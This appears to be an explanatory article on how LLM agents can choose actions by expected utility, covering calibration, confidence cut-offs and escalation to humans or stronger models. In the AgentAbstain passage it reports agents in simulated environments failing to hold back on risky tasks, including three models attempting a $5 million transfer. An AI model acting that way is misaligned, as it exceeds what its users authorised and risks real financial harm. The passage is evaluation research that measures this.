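# Choosing actions by expected utility when a language model is uncertain

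## Background: choosing under uncertainty with a language model

A large language model is a program that predicts text, one fragment at a time. Developers now use these models to build agents, which are systems that plan, look things up, call other software ("tools") and take actions with consequences, such as paying for a flight. An agent often has to choose before it knows everything relevant. Decision theory, the study of how beliefs and values should guide choice, has a standard rule for this situation, which is to choose the action with the highest expected utility. To calculate an action's expected utility, the agent gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is, then averages those numbers, weighting each by how likely the action is to lead to that outcome.

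A simpler alternative is a confidence threshold, where the system does not act on its own answer if a score falls below a cut-off. The expected-utility rule requires a probability for each relevant fact and a utility for each outcome. In a language-model agent, some or all of these numbers come from the model.

### One decision in a table

A traveller asks an assistant to book a flight, but her travel dates may still change. The assistant's two possible actions are to buy a refundable ticket or a cheaper non-refundable one. It must choose without knowing whether the dates will hold, and this unknown fact is called the state. Each cell below gives the outcome's utility for the traveller.

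| Action | Dates hold | Dates change | Expected utility if P(hold) = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable ticket | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Non-refundable ticket | 10 | 0 | 7 |

The assistant's belief is a probability distribution over the states, here 0.7 and 0.3. In general the expected utility of an action $a$ is

$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s)\,u(a,s)$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ and $u(a,s)$ is the utility of taking $a$ when $s$ is true. The non-refundable ticket comes to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and the refundable one is worth 6 whatever happens. With an unspecified probability $p$ that the dates hold, the non-refundable ticket is worth $10p$, which exceeds 6 once $p$ passes 0.6. That is the break-even probability. Estimates of 0.7 and 0.95 lead to the same purchase, so the assistant needs precision only near 0.6. The break-even point also moves with the stakes: if the refundable ticket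 were worth only 4, it would drop to 0.4.

Why average, and not, say, guard against the worst case? The usual answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets out, comes from two theorems. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered preferences over lotteries, options whose outcomes have known probabilities. They imposed four conditions:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two options.
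- Transitivity: the preferences contain no cycles.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change their order.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they rank options by the expected value of some utility function. Leonard Savage (1954) dropped the assumption that the probabilities are known. Under his axioms, a person's preferences among actions determine both a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome.

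People sometimes break these conditions, and this is not always foolish. In the Allais paradox, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 with a 33% chance, $2,400 with a 66% chance and nothing otherwise. The same people prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400, and no utility function fits both choices. The theorems also concern only consistency, so an assistant could satisfy every axiom while using a badly wrong probability for the dates or utilities that are not the traveller's.

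### Why an order of preference is not enough

Suppose the traveller tells the assistant only how she ranks the outcomes: a cheap ticket she can use, then a refundable one, then a wasted fare. The numbers 10, 6 and 0 fit that ranking, and so do 10, 9 and 0. If there is a 0.7 chance that the dates hold, the non-refundable ticket has an expected utility of 7 under both sets of numbers. The refundable ticket has 6 under the first set and 9 under the second, so her ranking alone doesn't determine which ticket is better. Numbers that record only an order are called ordinal utilities. Averaging requires cardinal utilities, in which the sizes of the differences are also meaningful.

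Frank Ramsey, and later von Neumann and Morgenstern, found a way to measure utilities with gambles. In this example, the method assigns 0 to the worst outcome and 10 to the best. The traveller then considers a gamble between those two outcomes and states the probability of the best one that would make the gamble exactly as good to her as the refundable ticket. If she answers 0.6, the ticket's utility is 6. The break-even probability in the table is therefore the refundable ticket's utility on a scale from 0 to 1. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, so doubling every utility and adding 1, which turns 6 and 7 into 13 and 15, doesn't change the choice. An agent that gets only rankings of outcomes from a model needs a further assumption before it can average utilities.

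### The world, the user and the answer

An agent can be unsure about the world, such as whether the travel dates will change or whether the booking site is returning current prices. It can be unsure what the user wants, such as which of a city's airports she means or how much losing the fare would bother her. It can also be unsure whether its own answer is correct, for instance after reading the fare conditions and concluding that a ticket is refundable.

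Different kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) suggest asking a clarifying question when a request is ambiguous, searching or handing the task over when knowledge is missing, and repeating the query or checking another source when a tool is unreliable. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) instead recommend abstaining when the input is ambiguous. That advice suits a system that can only answer or abstain, but an agent in conversation can also ask the user what they meant.

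The decision table can also include uncertainty about the user's preferences. If the assistant thinks the refundable ticket is equally likely to be worth 6 or 8 to this traveller, that ticket's expected utility is 7, and the two tickets tie. In *Position*, Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026) recommend treating utilities and costs in general as uncertain quantities that the system revises from feedback.

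A confidence score usually concerns the answer, but it is easy to use it by mistake as a probability about the world. An assistant could be 95% confident that the non-refundable ticket is the better purchase while giving the dates a 0.7 chance of holding. Entering 0.95 in the table instead of 0.7 would overstate that ticket's expected utility by 2.5. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys many agents that use uncertainty scores to trigger tool calls, questions or abstention. Lin and colleagues point out that a single score is not enough to determine which of those responses is right.

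### Getting a probability out of a model

Before each token (a word or part of a word), a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole output $y$ of $T$ tokens for a prompt $x$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Multiplying token probabilities gives long outputs low scores simply because they are long, so researchers often take the $T$-th root of the product, where $T$ is the number of tokens. Generating the output already produces these probabilities, but *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) notes that providers of frontier models do not consistently release them.

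Repeated sampling needs no such access. The developer sends the same prompt several times and counts how often the answers agree. This takes too much computation when each answer is a long sequence of actions. The count also measures how stable the model's output is, not how likely the event is. A model asked ten times whether the traveller's dates will hold may reply "yes" every time because yes is the likelier answer. The samples then agree completely, even though the probability that the dates will hold is only 0.7.

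A verbalised probability is a number that the model writes when a prompt asks for one. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask for a whole number from 0 to 100 and explain that 25 means a random guess among four options. The method works with any model and takes almost no extra compute, though no theory guarantees that the number tracks anything. The numbers are also coarse. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) studied eleven models and found that, on one task, ordinary chat models gave a multiple of five 91.4% of the time, while reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did so 61.1% of the time. Such rounding erases the difference between 0.58 and 0.62, which might matter to an agent with a break-even point of 0.6.

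Papamarkou and colleagues warn against using token probabilities as beliefs, even though they resemble beliefs more than the other sources do. A next-token distribution can be sharp while the fact that matters remains in doubt. Once a model has written "the dates will probably hold, so I will book the", the word "non-refundable" may be almost certain to follow, even though the dates are no surer than before. Michael and colleagues found that when a model names an answer in its written reasoning, the token probabilities of the final answer are heavily biased towards it. Probability can also be spread over several outputs when the answer is not in doubt. Lin and colleagues note that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" divide the probability among them, though all three give the same answer. Grouping outputs by meaning helps with sentences but less with actions, since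 two booking commands that differ by one digit may buy flights on different days.

Oh and colleagues tested how well such scores predict success on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a better score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Verbalised confidence had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.69, and the token-based scores between 0.47 and 0.66. They tested GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5, which are no longer current.

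### Calibration and how to measure it

Probabilities are calibrated if they agree with observed frequencies: of the claims a system gives 80%, about 80% turn out true. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ predictions into bins by stated probability, takes the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

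$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{observed}_b - \text{stated}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose the assistant has forecast whether the dates would hold for 100 travellers.

| Stated probability | Bookings | Dates held | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 40 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 25 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15, but only the error in the second row leads to a worse decision. In the first row, both 0.9 and the true 0.8 are above the break-even point of 0.6, so the non-refundable ticket is the right purchase either way. In the second row, the assistant buys the non-refundable ticket expecting 7 and gets 5 on average, when the refundable one would have given 6. ECE does not take the break-even point into account, so two systems with equal ECE can make decisions of quite different quality.

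A low ECE is not sufficient either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the extreme case, a system that always states its overall success rate and so has an ECE of zero. Here, the assistant would state 0.65 for every traveller and always buy the non-refundable ticket, for an average utility of 6.5. Forecasting 0.8 or 0.5, depending on the traveller, is equally well calibrated but yields an average of 7. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), distinguishes the two forecasts. It is 0.228 for the constant forecast and 0.205 for the informative one (lower is better). Unlike ECE, it also does not depend on how the analyst draws the bins.

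Even if the probability for each step of a plan is calibrated, multiplying them may not give a calibrated probability for the whole plan, because the steps may depend on each other. Lin and colleagues imagine two steps whose success depends on the same coin toss. A stated probability of 0.5 is calibrated for each step, and multiplying gives 0.25 for the plan. But the plan's true probability of success is 0.5 if both steps need heads, and 0 if one needs heads and the other needs tails.

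### How well calibrated current models are

Developers rarely publish calibration figures for their models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them. The evidence on calibration comes from outside studies, and their results vary a great deal with the task.

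Across their six question sets, Michael and colleagues found that the average stated confidence of 2024–25 models was 88%, while 79% of their answers were correct. Like people, the models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. One set asked for a person's age at death, for which official life tables supplied the true probabilities. When the guess had to fall within one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. For guesses within twenty years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

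ECE ranged from 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on the 200 multiple-choice questions of ffrench-Constant and colleagues. Newer models can do better. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports overconfidence of up to 29 percentage points among models tested in June 2026, and a gap of 0.1 points between average confidence and accuracy for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel in these averages, so a gap near zero is a weaker result than an ECE near zero.

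A model from the same family did very badly elsewhere. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and then to attempt them. An audit reduced the list to 87.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Mean stated | Share solved |
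|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

The model solved nine problems, a rate of 0.103, while its mean stated probability was 0.617. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513. No mathematician had solved these problems, and the model picked them for their high estimated chance of success, which selects for overestimates. The error would probably be smaller on problems that somebody else chose.

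A decision table depends most on forecasts about the world, and models' calibration on these is similarly uneven. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), GPT-5.4 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.033 on multiple-choice questions about the mechanisms behind future findings, but every model tested had an ECE between 0.16 and 0.31 on whether a given advance was feasible.

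There is less evidence on agents with tools. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models a short chart-reading quiz, on which GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and scored 97.1%. Its accuracy was 82.9% on harder questions that required searching a folder of financial documents, and 78.9% when irrelevant files surrounded the evidence. Sánchez reports that stated confidence on those questions was about the same for right and wrong answers. The study has only 41 such questions, and some of its conclusions change with the grading method.

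Faulty answer keys inflate some of the worst calibration error figures. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected errors in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions. On the items that needed revision, Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error fell from 74 to 45 points, which is still large.

Miscalibrated probabilities can still rank problems usefully. In the conjecture study, AUROC was 0.714, and the 17 problems with stated probabilities of at least 0.75 yielded four of the nine solutions. A good ranking may be enough for a cut-off tuned on past results. The expected-utility rule, however, multiplies the utilities by the stated probability, so its decisions depend on the value as well as the ranking. If the stated probability is 0.617 and the true probability is 0.103, the rule would wrongly approve any attempt whose break-even probability lies between the two. Given enough recorded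 outcomes from the same kind of task, a developer can correct for this by replacing each stated probability with the success rate observed at that value, but the eight conjectures in the study's 0.80–0.89 band would be too few.

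## Escalating when confidence falls below a threshold

An agent that doubts its answer can often escalate, which means handing the decision to a human or a stronger model. Escalating takes somebody's time, but acting on a wrong answer may do far more harm. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) shows how these two losses determine the confidence an agent needs before it acts alone.

### The cut-off that minimises expected cost

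Let $c_\ell$ be the cost of an escalation and $c_w$ the larger cost of acting on a wrong answer. Acting on a right answer costs nothing. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the decision table is:

| Action | Answer is right | Answer is wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | $c_w$ | $(1-p)\,c_w$ |
| Escalate | $c_\ell$ | $c_\ell$ | $c_\ell$ |

Escalating is cheaper when $c_\ell < (1-p)\,c_w$. Dividing both sides by $c_w$ and rearranging gives the rule: escalate when

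$$p < 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

Like the refundable ticket in the flight example, escalation costs the same whatever the truth is. The threshold is the break-even probability in the table, which depends only on the ratio of the two costs.

Suppose an agent is 0.9 confident that its action is correct. If an error is 4 times as bad as an escalation, the confidence threshold for acting is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The expected loss from acting is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 times the loss from escalating, so the agent should act. If an error is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 0.98 and the expected loss from acting is 5 times the loss from escalating, so the agent should escalate.

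DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also analyze biased confidence. If an agent's confidence is always too high by $\mu$, it escalates only when $p +\mu$ is below the cut-off, which in effect lowers the cut-off on the true probability by $\mu$. They prove that expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction, because an overconfident agent acts too often and an underconfident one escalates too often.

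Overconfidence does more damage when errors are worse. Suppose the agent's stated confidence is 0.1 too high. If an error is 4 times as bad as an escalation, the agent acts on answers whose true probability of being correct is as low as 0.65. Acting on such an answer has an expected loss of 0.35 × 4 = 1.4, compared with 1 for escalating. If an error is 50 times as bad, the agent acts on answers with a true probability as low as 0.88, and the expected loss rises to 0.12 × 50 = 6. A developer who knew about a constant bias could correct for it, for instance by raising the cut-off from 0.75 to 0.85 in the first case. A bias that changes from one kind of task to the next is much harder to correct.

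### When the rule agrees with expected utility

The same calculation works for any utilities. If acting yields $u_{\text{right}}$ or $u_{\text{wrong}}$ and escalating yields $u_{\text{esc}}$, the break-even probability is

$$\frac{u_{\text{esc}} - u_{\text{wrong}}}{u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}}}$$

For the two tickets this is (6 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.6, as before. So a confidence threshold gives the same decisions as expected utility, provided the agent has only two options, the utilities are the same in every case and its confidence is calibrated. The derivation also assumes that the helper is always right.

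Calibration matters less if the developer can tune the cut-off on past results. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a way to do this for content moderation. The method assigns a cost to each undetected misclassification and a cost to each human review, the latter based on the reviewers' time and hourly rate. A second model learns to produce a score from the first model's outputs. The developer tries different cut-offs on that score and applies the one with the lowest expected cost to new cases. The new cases have to resemble the old ones, and the developer has to tune the cut-off again if the cost of an error changes.

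**Stakes that vary.** Suppose the travel assistant has two bookings to make and is 0.9 confident about each. Counting an escalation as a loss of 1, a mistake on the first booking would be a loss of 4 and a mistake on the second a loss of 50. With a cut-off of 0.75, the assistant makes both bookings, for an expected loss of 0.4 + 5 = 5.4. With a cut-off of 0.98, it escalates both, for a loss of 2. The best plan is to make the first booking and escalate the second, for an expected loss of 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. No single cut-off can produce that plan, because the two bookings have the same confidence. The assistant would have to work out a separate cut-off for each booking from the loss a mistake would cause, which is an expected-utility calculation.

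There is some evidence that current agents do not adjust to the stakes by themselves. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task but refuse or ask for clarification on the other, which differs by a single change, such as a missing detail or a conflicting record. Across 17 models, agents correctly held back on 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something, for example by sending an email or deleting a file, and on 61.8% of the tasks that only asked for information. This comparison is indirect, because an action that changes something is not always high-stakes. Some of the failures were serious, though. Three models tried to transfer $5 million, and the payment failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

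The agents also averaged 80.6% accuracy at acting but only 59.1% at holding back. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. In tasks where the problem became apparent only during execution, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had returned the relevant information. The newest models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, now have successors.

An assistant may have more than two actions to choose from. Suppose it is 0.6 confident that the traveller wants to fly on Friday. Buying a ticket for the wrong day incurs a loss of 4, and escalating incurs a loss of 1. The assistant can also buy a ticket valid on both Friday and Saturday, which adds a loss of 0.5. The expected losses depend on how the remaining 0.4 of probability is divided among the other days.

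| Action | The other possible date is Saturday | The other possible date is next month |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a Friday ticket | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Buy the two-day ticket | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Escalate | 1 | 1 |

The assistant should buy the two-day ticket in the first case and escalate in the second, although its confidence in Friday is 0.6 in both. The choice depends on the probabilities of the other answers, which a confidence score for the top answer leaves out. Asking the traveller which day she means would be a fourth option.

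### A helper who may also be wrong

The third failure arises when the human or the stronger model makes mistakes too. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, gives the cut-off for this case. Let $q$ be the probability that the helper is right, $\gamma$ the cost of escalating and $L$ the cost of a wrong final answer. Escalating now has an expected cost of $\gamma + (1-q)L$, because the agent pays for the handover and may still end up with an error. Acting costs $(1-p)L$. The agent should therefore escalate when

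$$p < q - \frac{\gamma}{L}$$

With a perfect helper ($q = 1$), this is the rule from *Act or Escalate?*. If an error costs 4 times as much as an escalation, the cut-off under that rule is 0.75. It falls to 0.55 if the helper is right only 80% of the time. With this helper, an agent with a confidence of 0.7 that still used the 0.75 cut-off would escalate at an expected cost of 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8, when acting would have cost only 0.3 × 4 = 1.2.

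Shaikh's main interest is in a small model that hands over to a larger one partway through an answer. If $T - t$ steps remain and each costs $\kappa$, finishing the answer has an additional cost, and the cut-off rises to

$$q - \frac{\gamma}{L} + \frac{(T-t)\,\kappa}{L}$$

This formula compares escalating now with finishing the answer alone, but leaves out the option of writing a little more and then deciding with better evidence. In a simulation with $q = 0.9$, $\gamma = 0.15$, $L = 1$ and 40 steps at 0.002 each, the formula gives a first cut-off of 0.828. The small model started with a 0.60 chance of success, so many queries went to the larger model after a single step. The rule escalated 68% of queries and reached 93.4% accuracy. Shaikh also computed the best policy by working backwards from the last step, comparing the expected utility of escalating at each point with that of continuing.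 That policy escalated 40% of queries, reached 96.0% accuracy and used less computation.

Shaikh also simulated a small model that is confidently wrong by giving some of the failing queries the same signals as successful ones. As the share of such failures rose from 0 to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though the small model needed more help. Shaikh proves that, at the cut-off where the two costs are equal, the average excess cost of a decision is at most $L$ times the average gap between the estimated and the true probability of success.

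These formulas still treat the helper as equally reliable on every case. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, drop that assumption. They show that the best rule is to defer when the helper's probability of being right on this particular case exceeds the first model's by more than the cost of deferring. If the helper's error rate is constant, this reduces to a threshold on the first model's confidence. Such thresholds often work well in practice, but the paper identifies situations where they can fail:

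- The helper is a specialist. Suppose it is right on 95% of visa questions and 50% of baggage questions, the agent is 0.6 confident about one of each, and an error costs 4 escalations. The agent should escalate the visa question, because 0.95 − 0.25 is more than 0.6, and answer the baggage question itself.
- The correct answers are partly random. If nobody can predict whether the traveller's dates will hold, a larger model cannot either. The agent's confidence is low, but escalating only adds cost.
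- The cases in use differ from the training data, so the confidence scores no longer mean what they did.

Shaikh's small test on real models shows how much the helper's reliability can vary between tasks. Two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, attempted the same 257 programming tasks. The small model solved 62.3% and the large one 80.9%. The large model solved about 96% of the tasks that the small one solved, but only 54 of the 97 (55.7%) that the small one failed. An agent that set its cut-off with $q = 0.809$ would therefore greatly overestimate the benefit of escalating the tasks where it most needs help.

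In the same test, Shaikh used the small model's token probabilities to estimate its chance of success as it wrote, and escalated as soon as the estimate fell below a fixed cut-off. Reaching 75% accuracy this way took 30.2% fewer generated tokens than letting the small model finish before deciding whether to escalate. The comparison counts all tokens equally, although tokens from the larger model cost more. It covers one pair of models and one run. Because that run used a constant cut-off, the backward calculation that did best in the simulation remains untested on real models.

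### Where models set their own cut-off

To see what language models do when nobody gives them a cut-off, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions. Their four main datasets cover whether hotel guests cancelled a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. The correct answer is whatever the person did or preferred, so the human helper is right by definition.

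Each test took two turns. In the first, the model received a case along with a sentence on how predictable such cases are, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 were approved. It explained its reasoning in one sentence and made a prediction. In the second turn, it saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to the human. The baseline prompt did not mention the downside of either choice.

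For each model, the researchers plotted the escalation rate against accuracy and fitted a straight line. The model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which this line crosses 50%.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% |

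A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were always right, which no ratio of costs could justify. The other thresholds are not wrong in themselves, since the models were not given the costs. A threshold of 53% suits errors that cost about twice as much as an escalation, and one of 91% suits errors that cost about 11 times as much. But a developer who replaces GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini, from the same family, also unintentionally changes the implied cost of an error. Model size did not predict the threshold either.

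To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, the researchers removed the sentence about predictability and measured how often the model escalated. They then found the accuracy at which it had escalated equally often with the sentence included. By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 model-condition combinations (66%). GPT-5-mini looks well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%. But its estimates were up to 38 percentage points too low on loans and up to 27 too high on toxic comments, so shifting its threshold by a constant would not help.

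The method infers beliefs from behaviour and assumes that removing the sentence changes only the model's belief. But a model might also become more or less cautious because the prompt contains less information, and the calculation would count that as a change in confidence.

### Learning the rule without knowing the probability

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told models that a wrong answer is 4 times as bad as an escalation, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. They counted a decision as correct if the model escalated when the accuracy for that kind of case was below 75% and acted when it was above.

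| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Cost stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen3.5-9B, stating the cost made little difference unless the model also reasoned before it answered. More reasoning alone did not help either, since the model's predictions improved but it also escalated less often. Each change alone helped GPT-5-mini, possibly because its lowest setting still includes some reasoning. Even with both changes, Qwen3.5-9B made the wrong choice in 21% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 13%, although the prompt contained every number needed for the calculation.

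Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, removed nearly all of these errors. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on written solutions that take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio and compare the result with 1, the cost of an escalation. The examples covered three of the four datasets and cost ratios from 2 to 50. The trained model made about 100% of decisions correctly, including those on the film ratings, which were not in its training examples.

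When the researchers removed the accuracy from the prompt, the share of correct decisions fell to about 84%. The model still followed the steps and did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. So the training had taught it the rule, but not how likely its predictions were to be right.

Even 84% overstates the model's skill, because a made-up probability often leads to the right decision by luck. At a cost ratio of 50 the cut-off is 98%, so any guess between 75% and 85% leads the model to escalate, which is right unless the case is almost certain. At a ratio of 2 the cut-off is 50%, and the same guess leads it to act. The exact probability matters most at a ratio of 4, and there the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. An agent in real use is rarely told how accurate it will be, so it is likely to perform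 closer to the second result than to the first.

All of these tests involve two possible answers and fixed, known costs. The researchers list both as limitations.

### Deferring single steps to a larger model

An agent working through a long task can escalate individual steps. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026) describes a system in which a small model writes out its reasoning at each step and then names an action. The system calculates an uncertainty score from the action's token probabilities. If the score is above a cut-off, a large model reasons about the step from scratch, and the agent carries out the large model's action instead.

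To find the best place to measure uncertainty, the researchers had GPT-5.2 label 2,411 steps as sensible or not. Uncertainty scores from the action's tokens separated the two groups with an AUROC between 0.68 and 0.71, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Scores from the written reasoning's tokens did worse, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.68.

They chose the cut-off so that the small model, running alone on 100 practice tasks, would exceed it about five times per task. This choice does not directly account for how bad an error would be. However, Jitkrittum and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, limiting how often a system defers is equivalent to applying some penalty to each deferral. A developer who allows five calls per task has therefore decided how many calls it is worth making to avoid one error, probably without knowing the number.

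The main tests used two text-based environments: ALFWorld, where the agent does household chores, and MiniGrid, where it has to find a key and open a door. The table gives the results with Qwen3-80B as the small model and GPT-5.2 as the large one. The uncertainty score is perplexity, which is based on the average log probability of the tokens.

| System | Success on ALFWorld | Cost on ALFWorld (US dollars) | Success on MiniGrid |
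|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 68.3% | 9.22 | 85.5% |
| Deferring at random steps | 77.0% | 14.15 | 93.0% |
| Deferring when uncertain | 80.8% | 16.25 | 95.0% |
| Large model alone | 78.3% | 45.21 | 99.0% |

On ALFWorld, the combined system did at least as well as the large model for about a third of the price. It called the large model 1,447 times, compared with 9,898 when the large model worked alone. On MiniGrid, it closed most, but not all, of the performance gap with the large model.

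Little of this gain comes from the uncertainty score. Random deferral accounts for 8.7 of the 12.5 points gained on ALFWorld and 7.5 of the 9.5 on MiniGrid. The remaining 3.8 points on ALFWorld are not much larger than the statistical error, since the two success rates have standard deviations of 1.1 and 2.6 points. Deferring when uncertain also cost slightly more than deferring at random, because the small model's uncertainty rose as it got deeper into a failing attempt. It therefore deferred late, when the large model had a longer history to read.

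### Why predicting failure is not enough

An agent that escalates when its confidence falls below a threshold gets help in the cases where it is most likely to fail. These may not be the cases where help improves the outcome most, which are the ones to escalate under expected utility. Help may be unable to save a failing attempt, and the interruption may ruin an attempt that was going well.

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, put this into a formula. Let $f$ be the share of tasks that the agent fails by itself, $r$ the share of those failures that intervention turns into successes and $d$ the share of successes that it turns into failures. Intervention changes the success rate by

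$$f\,r - (1-f)\,d$$

which is positive only if $f > d/(r+d)$. The researchers trained a small critic model to predict from an unfinished attempt whether the agent would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94. When the predicted chance of failure exceeded 0.6, the system either undid the last action or added a warning to the agent's context. On a set of multi-step factual questions, the critic left GLM-4.7's success rate unchanged at best. With MiniMax-M2.1 as the agent, undoing actions reduced success from 64% to 38%. The critic was somewhat less accurate for MiniMax-M2.1, with an AUROC of 0.90, but that is still far better than most of the confidence scores in this field.

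The same researchers found a small benefit on ALFWorld, where the agent usually failed. In a pilot of 50 tasks with Qwen-3-8B, they estimated $r$ at 12% and $d$ at 56%. Intervention therefore does more good than harm only if the agent fails more than 0.56 / 0.68 = 82% of the time, and it failed 89% of the time. In the full test of 202 tasks, the largest statistically significant gain was 2.8 percentage points, from 5.8% to 8.6%. Such a pilot takes few resources and is mainly useful for identifying interventions that would do harm.

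Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured what help would have done at every step but the last, whereas most studies of this kind observe only the steps where a trigger fired. They took 1,864 completed attempts by two agents, based on Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, in ALFWorld, AppWorld (where agents write code to operate simulated apps) and an online shop. They returned to each of these steps, gave the agent one of four kinds of help and let it continue to the end. The help was a prompt to reflect, feedback from a critic, an action written by a stronger model, or advice based on past failures. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings, each scored for comparison with the original.

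On AppWorld, uncertainty scores predicted which attempts would fail with an AUROC of up to 0.73, but they were much worse at showing where help would work. For advice based on past failures, even the best score's ranking of the steps in a failed attempt correlated only weakly with how much help at each step improved the result. The median rank correlation was 0.15, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Scores that were good at predicting failure were no better than others at locating the useful step, and for one agent they tended to be worse.

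Finding the mistake did not show when to give help either. In attempts that help could rescue, the first step that a judge marked as wrong usually came in the last third, but help was most useful around the middle.

Help at a random step also lowered the average score of attempts that would have succeeded without it, by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of this loss may be due to chance rather than the help, because rerunning a perfect attempt from the middle can only match or lower its score.

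Li and colleagues then tested existing triggers on the same data. On AppWorld, ReDAct's trigger raised Gemma's success rate from 69.0% to 69.3% when the system could review a finished attempt, and to 69.4% when it had to decide during the attempt. On ALFWorld, it raised Qwen's success rate from 52.5% to 69.4% during the attempt, but giving help on every attempt did about as well, at 69.0%. These results don't test ReDAct as a whole, because the researchers reimplemented only its trigger and allowed help once per attempt, whereas the original system can defer many times.

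Their own method, VoS (Value of Steering), predicts how much the final score would change if the agent got help at a given step. It learns this from 14 uncertainty scores and the measured outcomes. The agent gets help at the step with the highest predicted gain, provided that gain exceeds a cut-off. The cut-off limits the share of successful attempts in the training data that the system disturbs, with the limit set between 5% and 30%. If the task score is the utility, the predicted gain is the difference in expected utility between helping the agent and leaving it alone. VoS therefore applies its threshold to the estimated benefit of helping rather than to the agent's confidence.

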